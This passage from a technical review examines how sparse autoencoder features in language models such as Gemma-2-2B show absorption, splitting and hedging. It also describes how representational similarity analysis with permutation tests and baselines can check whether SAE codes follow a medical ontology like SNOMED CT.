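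"A is for Absorption" also studies a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, using spelling because it provides a hierarchy with exact labels. For example, every "short" token is also a token that starts with S. The paper trains linear probes to read the first letter from the residual stream, then finds the SAE feature closest to each probe. In an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 3, the best feature for S had an F-score of 0.81. It was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead.

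The decoder direction of the "short" feature had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature's activation was about five times as large, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. After the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" feature, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the child's feature contained the parent's information and that the model used it.

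Chanin and colleagues then counted such cases. A case qualified if the probe detected the letter, all the main features for the letter were inactive, and removing one other feature, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active features per token. It occurred in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the main feature stays weakly active or several features share the parent's content. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, after which attention has already moved information about the letter to the position where the model produces its answer.

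These 2024 experiments used small models and a parent concept that has little to do with what words mean. They make absorption of disease categories plausible but do not measure it.

### Are the absorbing features really children?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, returned to the spelling task with 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They treated each feature as the set of tokens on which it is active. In one TopK SAE with about 4,000 features, the main feature for S was inactive on 682 tokens that start with S. Of these, 306 activated a feature for the fragment "st" that was also active on "estanding". Across the SAEs, about half the tokens that activated the absorbing features did not start with the letter in question. Many absorbing features therefore overlap with the letter without strictly being its children.

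In 99.99% of cases, neither the absorbing feature's set of tokens nor the parent feature's set contained the other. This follows almost directly from the definition of absorption, because the absorbing feature is active on tokens where the parent feature is not, so its set cannot lie inside the parent's. The result is therefore not strong evidence against a hierarchy.

The mechanism in TopK SAEs also differed from the one in the two-concept model, where the encoder subtracts the child from the parent's score. In the TopK SAEs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the parent's score was mostly still positive on the missed tokens, but other features scored higher and filled the available places. A researcher might therefore still find the parent in the scores before the TopK step.

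Allowing more active features per token raised the probability that the parent's feature was active when the child's was, from 0.41 in sparse SAEs to 0.99 in dense ones. But the features in the dense SAEs had also become polysemantic, so the high probability did not indicate a clean taxonomy.

Zhang and colleagues also found gaps in the hierarchy of meanings. Days of the week had their own features, but these often did not fall under the feature for time. But when most of a feature's tokens also belonged to a broader, still fairly specific feature, the broader one was a true general term for the narrower one in 70% of cases, as news media is for Reuters and CNN. Nesting can also be accidental. In artificial data with overlapping clusters and no parent-child labels, some features still appeared to contain others because of where the clusters lay.

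### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023. A small dictionary may have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found an example in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, where one feature was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L".

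Such splits were detected with a probe limited to $k$ of the SAE's features. For the letter L, going from one feature to two raised the F-score by about 0.08, while each further feature added less than 0.01. Two features thus captured nearly all of the SAE's information about the letter. Splits were more frequent in sparser SAEs. Chanin and colleagues do not regard splitting as a problem in itself, because the pieces are easy to find and together cover the broad concept, whereas absorption leaves exceptions that nobody would think to look for.

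In the two-concept model, absorption taken to its limit produces a complete split. Suppose every pneumonia in the training text were either bacterial or viral, and each kind had its own feature that also contained the pneumonia direction. A general pneumonia feature would never be active, so the SAE could use that feature for another concept. Real clinical notes often don't specify the cause, and the SAE may keep a general feature that is active only on those notes. That feature would resemble the "unspecified" codes in the ICD more than the parent concept in SNOMED CT.

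A feature may split along lines that don't match medical categories. The feature for the letter L split by capitalisation, and a pneumonia feature could split into one for the wording of X-ray reports and another for the wording of discharge letters. Both would be pneumonia features, but no ontology would have an entry for either. Such fragmentation of clinical findings is one reason to train SAEs to follow a given ontology.

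### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption and splitting can occur only when the dictionary has enough features to represent the specific concepts. A narrow dictionary has the opposite problem, and *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes it to the reconstruction term rather than the sparsity term.

Suppose that an SAE has only one feature for pneumonia and bacterial pneumonia. Its direction can be any mixture

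$$l = \cos\theta\, p + \sin\theta\, b$$

and it reconstructs each input as well as a single direction can. If 20% of inputs are $p$ and 5% are $p+b$, the average squared error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.2\sin^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta - \sin\theta)^2$$

A pure pneumonia feature ($\theta = 0$) has an error of 0.050. The minimum error is 0.038, at $\theta \approx 13°$, where the feature contains 0.24 times as much $b$ as $p$. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature SAE on data with these frequencies and found a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger L1 penalty does not remove the mixture, because the child occurs only where the feature would be active anyway.

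Hedging also occurs between concepts that are correlated but not hierarchical. In another test, the second concept was present on 20% of inputs with the first concept and on 10% of inputs without it. The single feature mixed the two under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When the researchers swapped these frequencies, making the second concept less common on inputs with the first, the feature contained a negative amount of the second concept, and a stronger penalty did not help. When the two concepts occurred independently, the feature represented only its own concept.

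To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old features had contained parts of other concepts, they should lose those parts once the concepts had their own features. The researchers therefore measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones. As controls, they used a copy of the SAE trained for equally long without added features, and a set of random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, they tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it still occurred in the widest.

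In one case that resembles a small taxonomy, a feature added to an SAE with 8,192 features came to represent CSS files (style sheets) in web pages. The existing feature that changed most along the new feature's direction was for "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets and other files.

Chanin and colleagues attribute these shifts to hedging because, in their artificial data, absorption changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder direction. Features in a large SAE interact in more ways than in a model with two concepts, so some of the shifts may have other causes. Still, the shifts depend strongly on width, as expected if hedging causes them.

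Hedging is likely to affect medical SAEs. SNOMED CT has several hundred thousand concepts, whereas the SAE in *Glyph* has 8,192 features. If a medical model represents even a tenth of those concepts, most of them must share features. A pneumonia feature could then include some of the direction for amoxicillin just because the two occur together, and its decoder direction would mix taxonomic and conceptual relations. A wider dictionary would reduce hedging but increase absorption. Hierarchical designs, which make a small group of general features reconstruct the input on their own, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

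### What would happen to two sibling diseases

Adding viral pneumonia to the example shows how much the dictionary matters. Let $v$ be a third unit vector, perpendicular to $p$ and $b$, and let viral pneumonia be $p+v$. The dense vectors for bacterial and viral pneumonia have a cosine of 0.5, regardless of how the SAE encodes them.

| Dictionary | Features | Cosine of the two sparse codes | Cosine of the two specific decoder directions |
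|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | $p$, $b$, $v$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Absorption | $p$, $(p+b)/\sqrt2$, $(p+v)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complete split | $(p+b)/\sqrt2$, $(p+v)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hedging | one mixture of $p$, $b$ and $v$ | 1 | no specific features |

A study that compares sparse codes could therefore find the two diseases moderately similar, unrelated or identical, even though the language model represents them the same way each time. Absorption and splitting remove the common part from the activations but keep it in the decoder directions, so low similarity between sparse codes does not show that the SAE has discarded the taxonomy.

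Hedging loses more information, because only the strength of one feature distinguishes the siblings in the code. It would also be easy to mistake for success, since a dictionary too small to distinguish sibling diseases would get a perfect score on a test that only measured whether their codes were similar.

### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

Researchers usually describe absorption, splitting and hedging as failures to recover a true set of concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) argue that SAE features are better understood as themes. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of a few topics. In latent Dirichlet allocation, the classic version, a topic is a list of words with probabilities, so a respiratory topic might give high probability to "pneumonia", "cough", "X-ray" and "amoxicillin".

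Their version works on embeddings, which are dense vectors that represent whole documents or images. Each topic has a direction, and an embedding $D$ is a sum of many small contributions along the topic directions plus random noise. Let the columns of $W$ be the topic directions and let $a$ contain the total strength of each topic in the document. The most probable strengths are then those that minimise

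$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa\rVert_2^2 + \beta\lVert a\rVert_1, \qquad a \ge 0$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\beta$ sets how quickly large total strengths become improbable. This is the L1 loss of an SAE, up to scaling. A similar argument yields the TopK version by fixing the number of active topics.

If features are themes, a medical SAE might group pneumonia with its drugs and tests instead of with its sibling diseases. Girrbach and Akata do not make this prediction for medicine, but it follows from their view. Notes on patients with pneumonia often mention a chest X-ray and antibiotics, while bacterial and viral pneumonia are usually alternative diagnoses. The features would then reflect conceptual relations and show little of the taxonomy.

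The derivation assumes that each topic has a single fixed direction and that the strengths of different topics are independent given the document's mixture. A taxonomy violates the independence assumption because a child concept is never present without its parent. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that their derivation covers only SAEs with independent features and suggest hierarchical designs as an extension.

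A larger difficulty is that the same loss can be derived from other assumptions. If concept strengths are independent and exponentially distributed with rate $\beta$, their negative log-probability is $\beta\lVert a\rVert_1$ plus a constant. This assumption does not involve documents or themes, and the concepts could just as well be entries in SNOMED CT. The earlier derivation therefore shows that themes are compatible with the loss, but the loss alone does not imply that features will be themes.

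The absorption argument also doesn't depend on how the concepts are related. It requires only that one concept be present whenever another is, and the arithmetic would be the same if $b$ stood for amoxicillin and every input with amoxicillin also contained pneumonia. The choice of input to the SAE may therefore matter more than which account of the loss is right. At the token "pneumonia", the residual stream can represent both the disease and its general category. The drug has its own token, "amoxicillin", although attention can bring in some of the context. An embedding of the whole note combines the disease, the drug and the test in one vector.

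All the experiments by Girrbach and Akata use embeddings of whole documents or images. They trained SAEs on five text collections, including news, reviews and tweets, and learned a list of words for each feature. They then merged features with similar words into 50 to 500 topics. A language model judged the topics, partly by trying to pick out the one word in six that didn't come from the same topic as the others. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54% of the time on these topics, compared with 45% on those from the best of eight other topic models and 17% for guessing. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%.

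These scores show that SAE features are useful for building coherent topics, but not that the topics are themes rather than categories. Some of the coherence comes from the merging step, which groups features by the similarity of their words. The judge also rated each topic's top 20 words from 0 to 100, and its instructions gave a list of citrus fruits as an example of a perfect score. A list of sibling diseases would fit that standard better than a disease with its drugs and tests. When given a document and one of its active topics, the judge rated the topic relevant only 38% of the time, though the best competing model reached only 29%.

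The topics found in image collections include both kinds of grouping. "Fluffy Animals" is close to a category, while "Live Performance" describes a scene with people, instruments and a stage. To test directly whether the unit of input determines the grouping, one could train one SAE on a medical language model's token activations and another on its embeddings of whole notes. If it does, pneumonia should share features with amoxicillin mainly in the second SAE.

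## How to test whether concept similarities follow an ontology

Because sibling diseases can have identical, similar or unrelated sparse codes, a few hand-picked pairs can't show whether the codes follow an ontology. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, takes many concepts and correlates the pairwise distances between their sparse codes with their pairwise distances in the ontology. RSA only requires the sparse codes and the ontology to cover the same concepts.

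*Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compares language models with Wikidata, a general knowledge base, using RSA among other methods. On 20,000 common English words, larger models mostly matched Wikidata better. A test of medical SAEs can follow the same plan, but it must also separate taxonomic from conceptual relations and rule out trivial explanations.

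### Concepts and contexts

Most entries in a medical ontology are rare in text. In *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026), 204 clinical notes yielded 5,317 concepts, more than half of which appeared in only one note. Song and colleagues treat a concept's vector as its true meaning plus estimation noise, and prove that for rare concepts the noise outweighs the differences between concepts. A random sample from SNOMED CT might therefore show no taxonomy in any representation, so it is better to choose concepts that the model can answer questions about.

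The terms should also have one main meaning. Christiansen and colleagues mapped the vectors of one model, OPT-6.7B, onto Wikidata's. The right entry was among the 50 nearest for 60% of words with a single meaning but only 39% of words with four or more. "Cold" and "discharge" are medical examples of words with several meanings.

The two kinds of relation should vary independently across the chosen concepts. *Similar object shape representation encoded in the inferolateral occipitotemporal cortex*, a brain-imaging study, used words for objects whose similarity in shape was unrelated to their conceptual association. It included only man-made objects, partly because a single table that mixes taxonomic and thematic relations could be misleading.

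Each term then needs a context. Using "The patient has pneumonia" for diseases and "The patient takes amoxicillin" for drugs would make all diseases look alike and all drugs look alike, however the model represents the terms themselves. A neutral frame that suits both, such as "The next term is pneumonia", avoids this. Real clinical notes create a different bias, because attention can add information about a drug to the vector at "pneumonia" if the note has already mentioned that drug. Results from neutral frames and from notes are both useful, but similarities measured in notes can also reflect which terms appear together.

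### From terms to distances

"Myocardial infarction" is several tokens long, so the model produces several vectors for it. The simplest choice is to use the last token's vector, because the model has processed the whole name by then. This works badly for "heart failure" and "renal failure", which both end in "failure". The alternative is to average the vectors of all the tokens in the name.

Averaging a name's token vectors before encoding them can give a different result from encoding each token and then averaging. For example, a feature might have encoder scores of 1.5 and 0 on the two tokens of a name, and activate only by the amount its score exceeds 1. If we encode first, its average activation is 0.25. If we average first, its score is 0.75 and it stays inactive. Encoding first is safer because SAEs learn from single-token vectors. But then longer names tend to activate more features,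 which can make their codes differ from those of short names for no medical reason.

For sparse codes, one common distance is the Jaccard distance between the sets $A$ and $B$ of active features:

$$J(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

This measure ignores how strongly each feature activates. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, accounts for activation strength and works for both codes and dense vectors. Before calculating either measure, it helps to remove what all the terms share, such as features that are active on any medical word.

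### Distances in the ontology

The usual taxonomic distance is the number of is-a links on the shortest path between two concepts. It counts every link equally, although the step from disease to lung disease is much larger than the step from bacterial pneumonia to pneumococcal pneumonia. Measures based on the depth of the nearest common ancestor partly correct for this.

Each conceptual relation should have its own table, such as one for treatment and one for body site. Some relations, such as body site, can't be separated from the taxonomy. SNOMED CT derives many is-a links from definitions that include the finding site, so diseases of the same organ are often close in both the taxonomy table and the body site table. Treatment is a better choice because it links concepts from different branches, and UMLS provides data on it.

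### Correlation and permutation

The usual final steps, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025), are to take the entries above each table's diagonal, so that each pair counts once, and to compute Spearman's $\rho$ between the two sets. Spearman's $\rho$ correlates ranks instead of raw values, which suits this comparison because cosine distance isn't expected to be proportional to the number of is-a links.

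The standard significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations, but pairs that share a concept are not independent. A hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs, and one badly represented concept affects 99 of them. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the concept labels in one table and recalculating $\rho$ many times. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the true one, that give a $\rho$ at least as high as the true labels. Shuffling individual distances instead would remove the dependence between pairs and make chance agreement look rarer than it is.

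### An example with four concepts

Suppose that a model builds four concepts from perpendicular directions of length 1:

- myocardial infarction = disease + cardiac + its own part
- pneumonia = disease + infection + its own part
- aspirin = drug + cardiac + its own part
- amoxicillin = drug + infection + its own part

The taxonomic distance is 1 between the two diseases and between the two drugs, and 2 otherwise. The treatment distance is 1 between each disease and its drug, and 2 otherwise. One SAE has a feature for every direction. In another, the two disease-specific features have absorbed the "disease" direction, so the general disease feature stays inactive. The table gives Jaccard distances for the codes and cosine distances for the dense vectors.

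| Pair | Taxonomic | Treatment | Code, separate features | Code, "disease" absorbed | Dense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarction, pneumonia | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Infarction, aspirin | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Infarction, amoxicillin | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pneumonia, aspirin | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pneumonia, amoxicillin | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
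| Aspirin, amoxicillin | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| **ρ with taxonomy** | | | **0.50** | **−0.22** | **0.50** |
| **ρ with treatment** | | | **0.50** | **0.89** | **0.50** |

With separate features, the code reflects both relations equally, as the dense vectors do. With absorption, the code holds the same information but appears to be organised by treatment. The size of this change depends on the distance measure. With cosine distances between the absorbed codes, the two correlations would be 0 and 0.71.

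None of these correlations can be significant. There are 24 ways to assign four labels, but only three ways to divide four concepts into two pairs, so shuffling the labels produces only three distinct taxonomies, including the true one. The p-value therefore can't be below 1/3 for the taxonomy, or for treatment. Even if all six distances in both tables were different, p could not fall below 1/24. With four diseases and four drugs, the lowest possible values would be 1/35 for the taxonomy and 1/105 for treatment.

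The final step should use a correlation. Christiansen and colleagues compared their distance tables by cosine similarity, which is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. In the example above, the taxonomic and treatment tables have a cosine of 0.89 but a rank correlation of −0.50.

### Separating the two relations

The correlation of −0.50 arises because a pair that is close in one table is always far apart in the other. Agreement with treatment therefore lowers the correlation with taxonomy. A partial correlation adjusts for this. If $C$ is the code's distance table, $T$ the taxonomic table and $R$ the treatment table, then

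$$\rho_{CT\cdot R} = \frac{\rho_{CT} - \rho_{CR}\,\rho_{TR}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{CR}^2)(1-\rho_{TR}^2)}}$$

For the SAE with separate features, both partial correlations are 1, because the two relations together fully explain the ranks. For the SAE with absorption, the partial correlation is 0.93 for treatment and 0.58 for taxonomy. The taxonomic value is positive, even though the raw correlation is −0.22, because the two drugs still share a feature.

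*Representation of event and object concepts in ventral anterior temporal lobe* applies this method to brain scans of people thinking about 60 concepts. It correlates neural distances with distances in meaning while controlling for visual similarity. Its permutation test shuffles the labels in the tables of semantic and visual distances. If both tables are shuffled the same way, the test breaks only their link to the brain data and preserves their relation to each other.

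The two raw correlations depend on how many close pairs each table has, so comparing them does not reliably show which relation dominates. Extending the example to ten diseases, each with its own drug, gives 90 taxonomically close pairs but only ten treatment pairs. The SAE with separate features would then have correlations of 0.90 with taxonomy and 0.22 with treatment, although its design has not changed. Absorption of "disease" would change these to 0.38 and 0.49. It is therefore more informative to compare the same relation across the dense vectors and the sparse codes than to compare taxonomy with treatment.

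### Names, frequency and co-occurrence

Medical names often reflect the taxonomy. "Bacterial pneumonia" and "viral pneumonia" share a word, and many penicillins end in "-cillin". Feature similarities that reflected only spelling would therefore still correlate with the ontology. One control is to build another distance table from the tokens that two names share and include it in the partial correlation. Another is to repeat the test with synonyms, such as "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction".

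Concept frequency matters particularly for SAEs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of SAE on artificial vectors made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four still explained about 71% of the variance. In medicine, general concepts tend to be more common than specific ones, so an SAE might represent two rare diseases with only general features, making them look like close siblings. Two ways to test for this are to use a table of differences in log frequency between concepts and to repeat the analysis on concepts of similar frequency.

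The usual measure of co-occurrence is normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}}{-\ln P_{ij}}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that both concepts appear in the same note. It is 0 for independent concepts and 1 for concepts that only ever appear together. *Semantic Analysis of SNOMED CT Concept Co-occurrences in Clinical Documentation using MIMIC-IV* (2025) plots this measure against the cosine similarity of the concepts' embeddings, using hospital notes. In early notes, most cosines lay between 0.7 and 0.9, while NPMI ranged from negative to positive. One cluster contained anatomical structures such as the left atrium and the right lung, which are taxonomically related and also appear together in imaging reports. Without a control for co-occurrence, a researcher might credit their similarity to the taxonomy.

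Conceptual relations can themselves cause co-occurrence, so the same control can remove too much. *Neural underpinnings of thematic and taxonomic processing in indirect semantic priming* defines thematic relations, such as car and gasoline, by co-occurrence in events. Similarly, if pneumonia and amoxicillin are similar because clinicians prescribe one for the other, notes will mention them together because of the prescribing. A treatment correlation could therefore reflect treatment even if it vanishes after the adjustment, though one that survives is stronger evidence that the similarity involves more than shared text.

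A code that merely separates diseases from drugs would pass the basic permutation test, which shuffles all concepts together. Shuffling diseases only among diseases, and drugs only among drugs, preserves that division and so tests whether similarities also follow the ontology's finer structure.

### Random and untrained baselines

An SAE's codes might correlate with an ontology even if training had taught the SAE nothing useful. Korznikov and colleagues propose three baselines for SAE evaluations in general. One keeps the decoder directions at their random starting values and trains the rest. Another does the same with the encoder's directions. The third lets the decoder directions move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of where they started. These are the results for SAEs with about 160 active features per token on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

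| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probe column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature; guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others. The SAE with the nearly random decoder scored 0.88, and the trained one 0.90, on an automated test of whether a language model could describe features well enough to predict their activations.

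Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on these measures. Over 30 comparisons in two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. The third baseline is also only partly random. Its encoder trains freely, and a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that point. The two fully frozen baselines are fairer evidence, and they still score well enough that a respectable SAE score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

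For RSA, the frozen encoder is the most important baseline. If its rows are random and a feature is active when its score exceeds a threshold, then for two dense vectors of equal length, the chance that a feature is active on both depends only on the angle between them, and rises as the angle shrinks. With enough features, the codes' Jaccard distances will rank the pairs in the same order as the dense cosine distances. A random encoder would therefore give about 0.50 for both correlations in the four-concept example. Because a random encoder can produce a positive $\rho$ from the similarities between the dense vectors, a positive $\rho$ in a trained SAE is not evidence that the SAE learned the taxonomy during training. The informative result is a $\rho$ above or below the frozen encoder's.

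Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the baselines on the same data with the same settings, using several random seeds, and examining the gap on each measure separately. They also cite work that found SAE features in transformers with random weights. Such a transformer is useful here because its vectors contain no learned meaning, so if its SAE codes correlate with SNOMED CT, the likely cause is that related concepts share tokens in their names.

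*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) scores SAE features of the image model DINOv2 by how completely the image classes that activate them fill a branch of an ontology. Features from trained SAEs scored substantially higher than random projections. Ninety features at layer 36 that responded to several classes had a perfect score, including features for whales and for woodwind instruments.

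### The reconstruction and the code

If the codes fit the taxonomy less well than the dense vectors do, the SAE may have lost information about the taxonomy, or it may have kept the information in a form that similarities between codes don't show. Running RSA on the reconstructions $\hat{x}$ helps to distinguish these cases. In the four-concept example, the SAE with absorption reconstructs every vector exactly, so both correlations are still 0.50 in the reconstructions. If the correlation fell there too, that would suggest the SAE had lost some of the information.

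Dense and sparse distances can disagree even when the features are perfect, because dense similarities also depend on the inner products between feature directions. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that the RSA correlation between two networks with the same features is approximately the cosine similarity of the networks' tables of inner products. For 16,384 features packed at random into 2,304 dimensions, this correlation is about 0.12. The same formula gives a correlation of only about 0.35 between a network's dense vectors and its own true features.

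These figures assume that features are uncorrelated. Features that follow a taxonomy are correlated, so real dense and sparse tables should agree more closely than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues also tested pairs of the image models DINO and CLIP. In most cases, one model's SAE code predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they used linear regression instead of RSA, and they had trained the SAEs jointly to share a code.

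*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between two kinds of alignment for SAEs trained on different models. In the first, the code from one model can reconstruct the other model's vector. In the second, the two codes match. The two kinds are equivalent if reconstruction is perfect and no two codes decode to the same vector. When a dictionary has more features than dimensions, different codes can decode to the same vector unless sparsity prevents it. In the paper's experiments, neither kind of alignment reliably produced the other, which is a good reason to report RSA separately for the code and the reconstruction.

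### Water words and temperatures

*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) applies RSA to dense vectors and then examines SAE features for the same concepts. It tests whether Gemma-2-2B arranges 18 water words, such as "ice", "fog" and "boiling water", in the same way as the matching Celsius temperatures. The second distance table comes from the model's vectors for temperatures rather than from an ontology. Each concept's vector is the average residual-stream activation over texts that express the concept, minus the average over texts that don't.

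The comparison uses "moves", which are differences between two concepts in the same domain. For example, the move from icy to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 to 100 °C. Subtraction cancels what the two concepts share, so temperature stands out more. Cowley and colleagues computed the cosine distances among 49 water moves, did the same for the matching Celsius moves, and correlated the two sets of distances. At layer 10, the correlation $\rho$ was 0.62.

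With shuffled labels, the mean $\rho$ was 0.31 rather than zero, because two moves that share an endpoint are similar whatever temperatures the words are assigned. The $\rho$ for the true labels was still far outside the shuffled range ($p \le 0.0002$), and two models with 32 billion parameters gave similar results. Comparing the concept vectors directly gave a lower $\rho$ of 0.33, against a shuffled mean of about zero. Another of the paper's tests shows most clearly why the shuffled comparison is needed. It matched roles across professions, such as doctor with lawyer and patient with client. For medicine and law, $\rho$ was 0.84, but this was not significantly higher than with shuffled labels ($p = 0.15$).

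Much of the agreement in the water result may come from the words themselves rather than from sophisticated knowledge of physics, because $\rho$ was already 0.56 at the earliest layer tested. Cowley and colleagues also note that they have not shown that the model uses the arrangement.

They then ran the same texts through an SAE with about 16,000 features and listed the 20 strongest features for each concept. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none, and neither did "steam" and "105 °C". When a word and its temperature shared a feature, it was generic. Ice, hail, snow, frost and sleet each shared a feature for seasonal weather and winter clothing with their temperatures. The mean Jaccard similarity was 0.016 for matching concepts and 0.012 for non-matching concepts. Since one shared feature out of 20 gives a similarity of 0.026, matching concepts shared about 0.6 features on average.

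Cowley and colleagues conclude that SAEs would not have revealed the relation between the two domains, but the overlap of top features is weaker evidence for this than RSA on the codes would be. Overlap tests whether a water word and its temperature have the same features, whereas the dense analysis tested whether the two domains have the same internal arrangement. The dense moves also show little similarity when compared directly, with a mean cosine of only 0.07 between a water move and its Celsius counterpart.

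Two domains can have matching arrangements without sharing any features. Suppose that icy water activates features 1 and 2, warm water activates 2 and 3, and boiling water activates 3 and 4. Suppose also that 1 °C activates features 5 and 6, 35 °C activates 6 and 7, and 100 °C activates 7 and 8. In both domains, neighbours are 0.67 apart and the extremes are 1 apart, so RSA on the codes would show perfect agreement.

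The top-20 list also omits activation strengths and every feature ranked below 20th. It counts two features with nearly the same decoder direction as entirely different. Cowley and colleagues report no permutation test for the small gap between 0.016 and 0.012. A fairer test would subtract the sparse codes to obtain moves in feature space, compute distances within each domain, and compare $\rho$ with its value under shuffled labels. If $\rho$ fell to the shuffled level, the codes would have lost the arrangement, but if it stayed well above that level, they would have kept it in separate sets of features.

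## Patterns in the directions and effects of features

RSA starts from concepts a researcher has chosen, but a researcher can also treat every decoder direction in the dictionary as a point in space and look for patterns among the points. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) did this for Gemma-2-2B in *The Geometry of Concepts*, mostly with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. They looked at three scales: small sets of features, large regions, and the whole cloud of points.

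### Parallelograms and word length

If a model represents a relation by a fixed shift, then "Vienna" minus "Austria" should be about the same vector as "Bern" minus "Switzerland", and the four points form a parallelogram. Parallelograms could therefore be evidence of conceptual relations. If the two differences have the same direction but different lengths, the points form a trapezoid. A medical example of a fixed shift would be a constant difference between each disease and its usual drug.

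Li and colleagues computed the differences between pairs of vectors and clustered them, expecting each cluster to correspond to one relation. They found mostly noise among the decoder directions. They then tried the model's dense activations at an early layer, using word pairs with known relations, but clean parallelograms were rare there too. One reason was that the largest component of the differences mostly reflected word length.

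Differences in word length can hide a relation that pairs of words share. Suppose going from a country to its capital shifts the vector by 1 in one direction, and each letter in a word adds 0.2 in a perpendicular direction. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", while "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland". The two differences are (1, −0.2) and (1, −1.4), and their cosine is only 0.73, compared with 1 when the word-length coordinate is removed.

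Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups relative to the spread within each group. The clusters became much tighter and the parallelograms clearer. But the method uses the relation labels to choose its directions, so it would also tighten arbitrary groups to some extent. Tests with shuffled labels or held-out word pairs would show how much of the improvement is real, but Li and colleagues report neither. The clearer parallelograms are in the dense activations, not in the SAE's dictionary, although the abstract presents them as part of the dictionary's structure.

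### Regions of code, dialogue and scientific text

The evidence is better at the middle scale. Li and colleagues took an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 12 and ran 50,000 documents through the model. They counted two features as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Their preferred measure of co-occurrence was the phi coefficient,

$$\phi = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\sqrt{P_i(1-P_i)\,P_j(1-P_j)}}$$

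where $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the shares of blocks in which each feature is active, and $P_{ij}$ is the share in which both are. It is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always occur together.

They grouped the features by $\phi$ alone, without using their directions, and called the groups lobes. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose was mainly split between a lobe for short messages and dialogue and a lobe for scientific papers.

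Two tests showed that features in the same lobe also tend to have similar decoder directions. In the first, Li and colleagues grouped the features separately by the cosines between their directions, then used adjusted mutual information to measure how well these groups matched the lobes. This score is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings, and it was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled labels. In the second, a classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its direction, and its accuracy on held-out features was 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions.

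Numbers this large rule out chance, but the agreement could still be weak, because chance agreement varies very little with 16,000 features. For two lobes of equal size, 954 standard deviations corresponds to an adjusted mutual information of only 0.06, by a rough calculation. Two groupings reach that value if they agree on 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance.

The null models are also fairly easy to beat. A feature's encoder row and decoder direction are usually roughly aligned, so features with similar decoder directions tend to activate on similar text in almost any SAE. Shuffled labels and random directions remove this relationship. An SAE with partly frozen weights, or one trained on a transformer with random weights, would be a stricter comparison.

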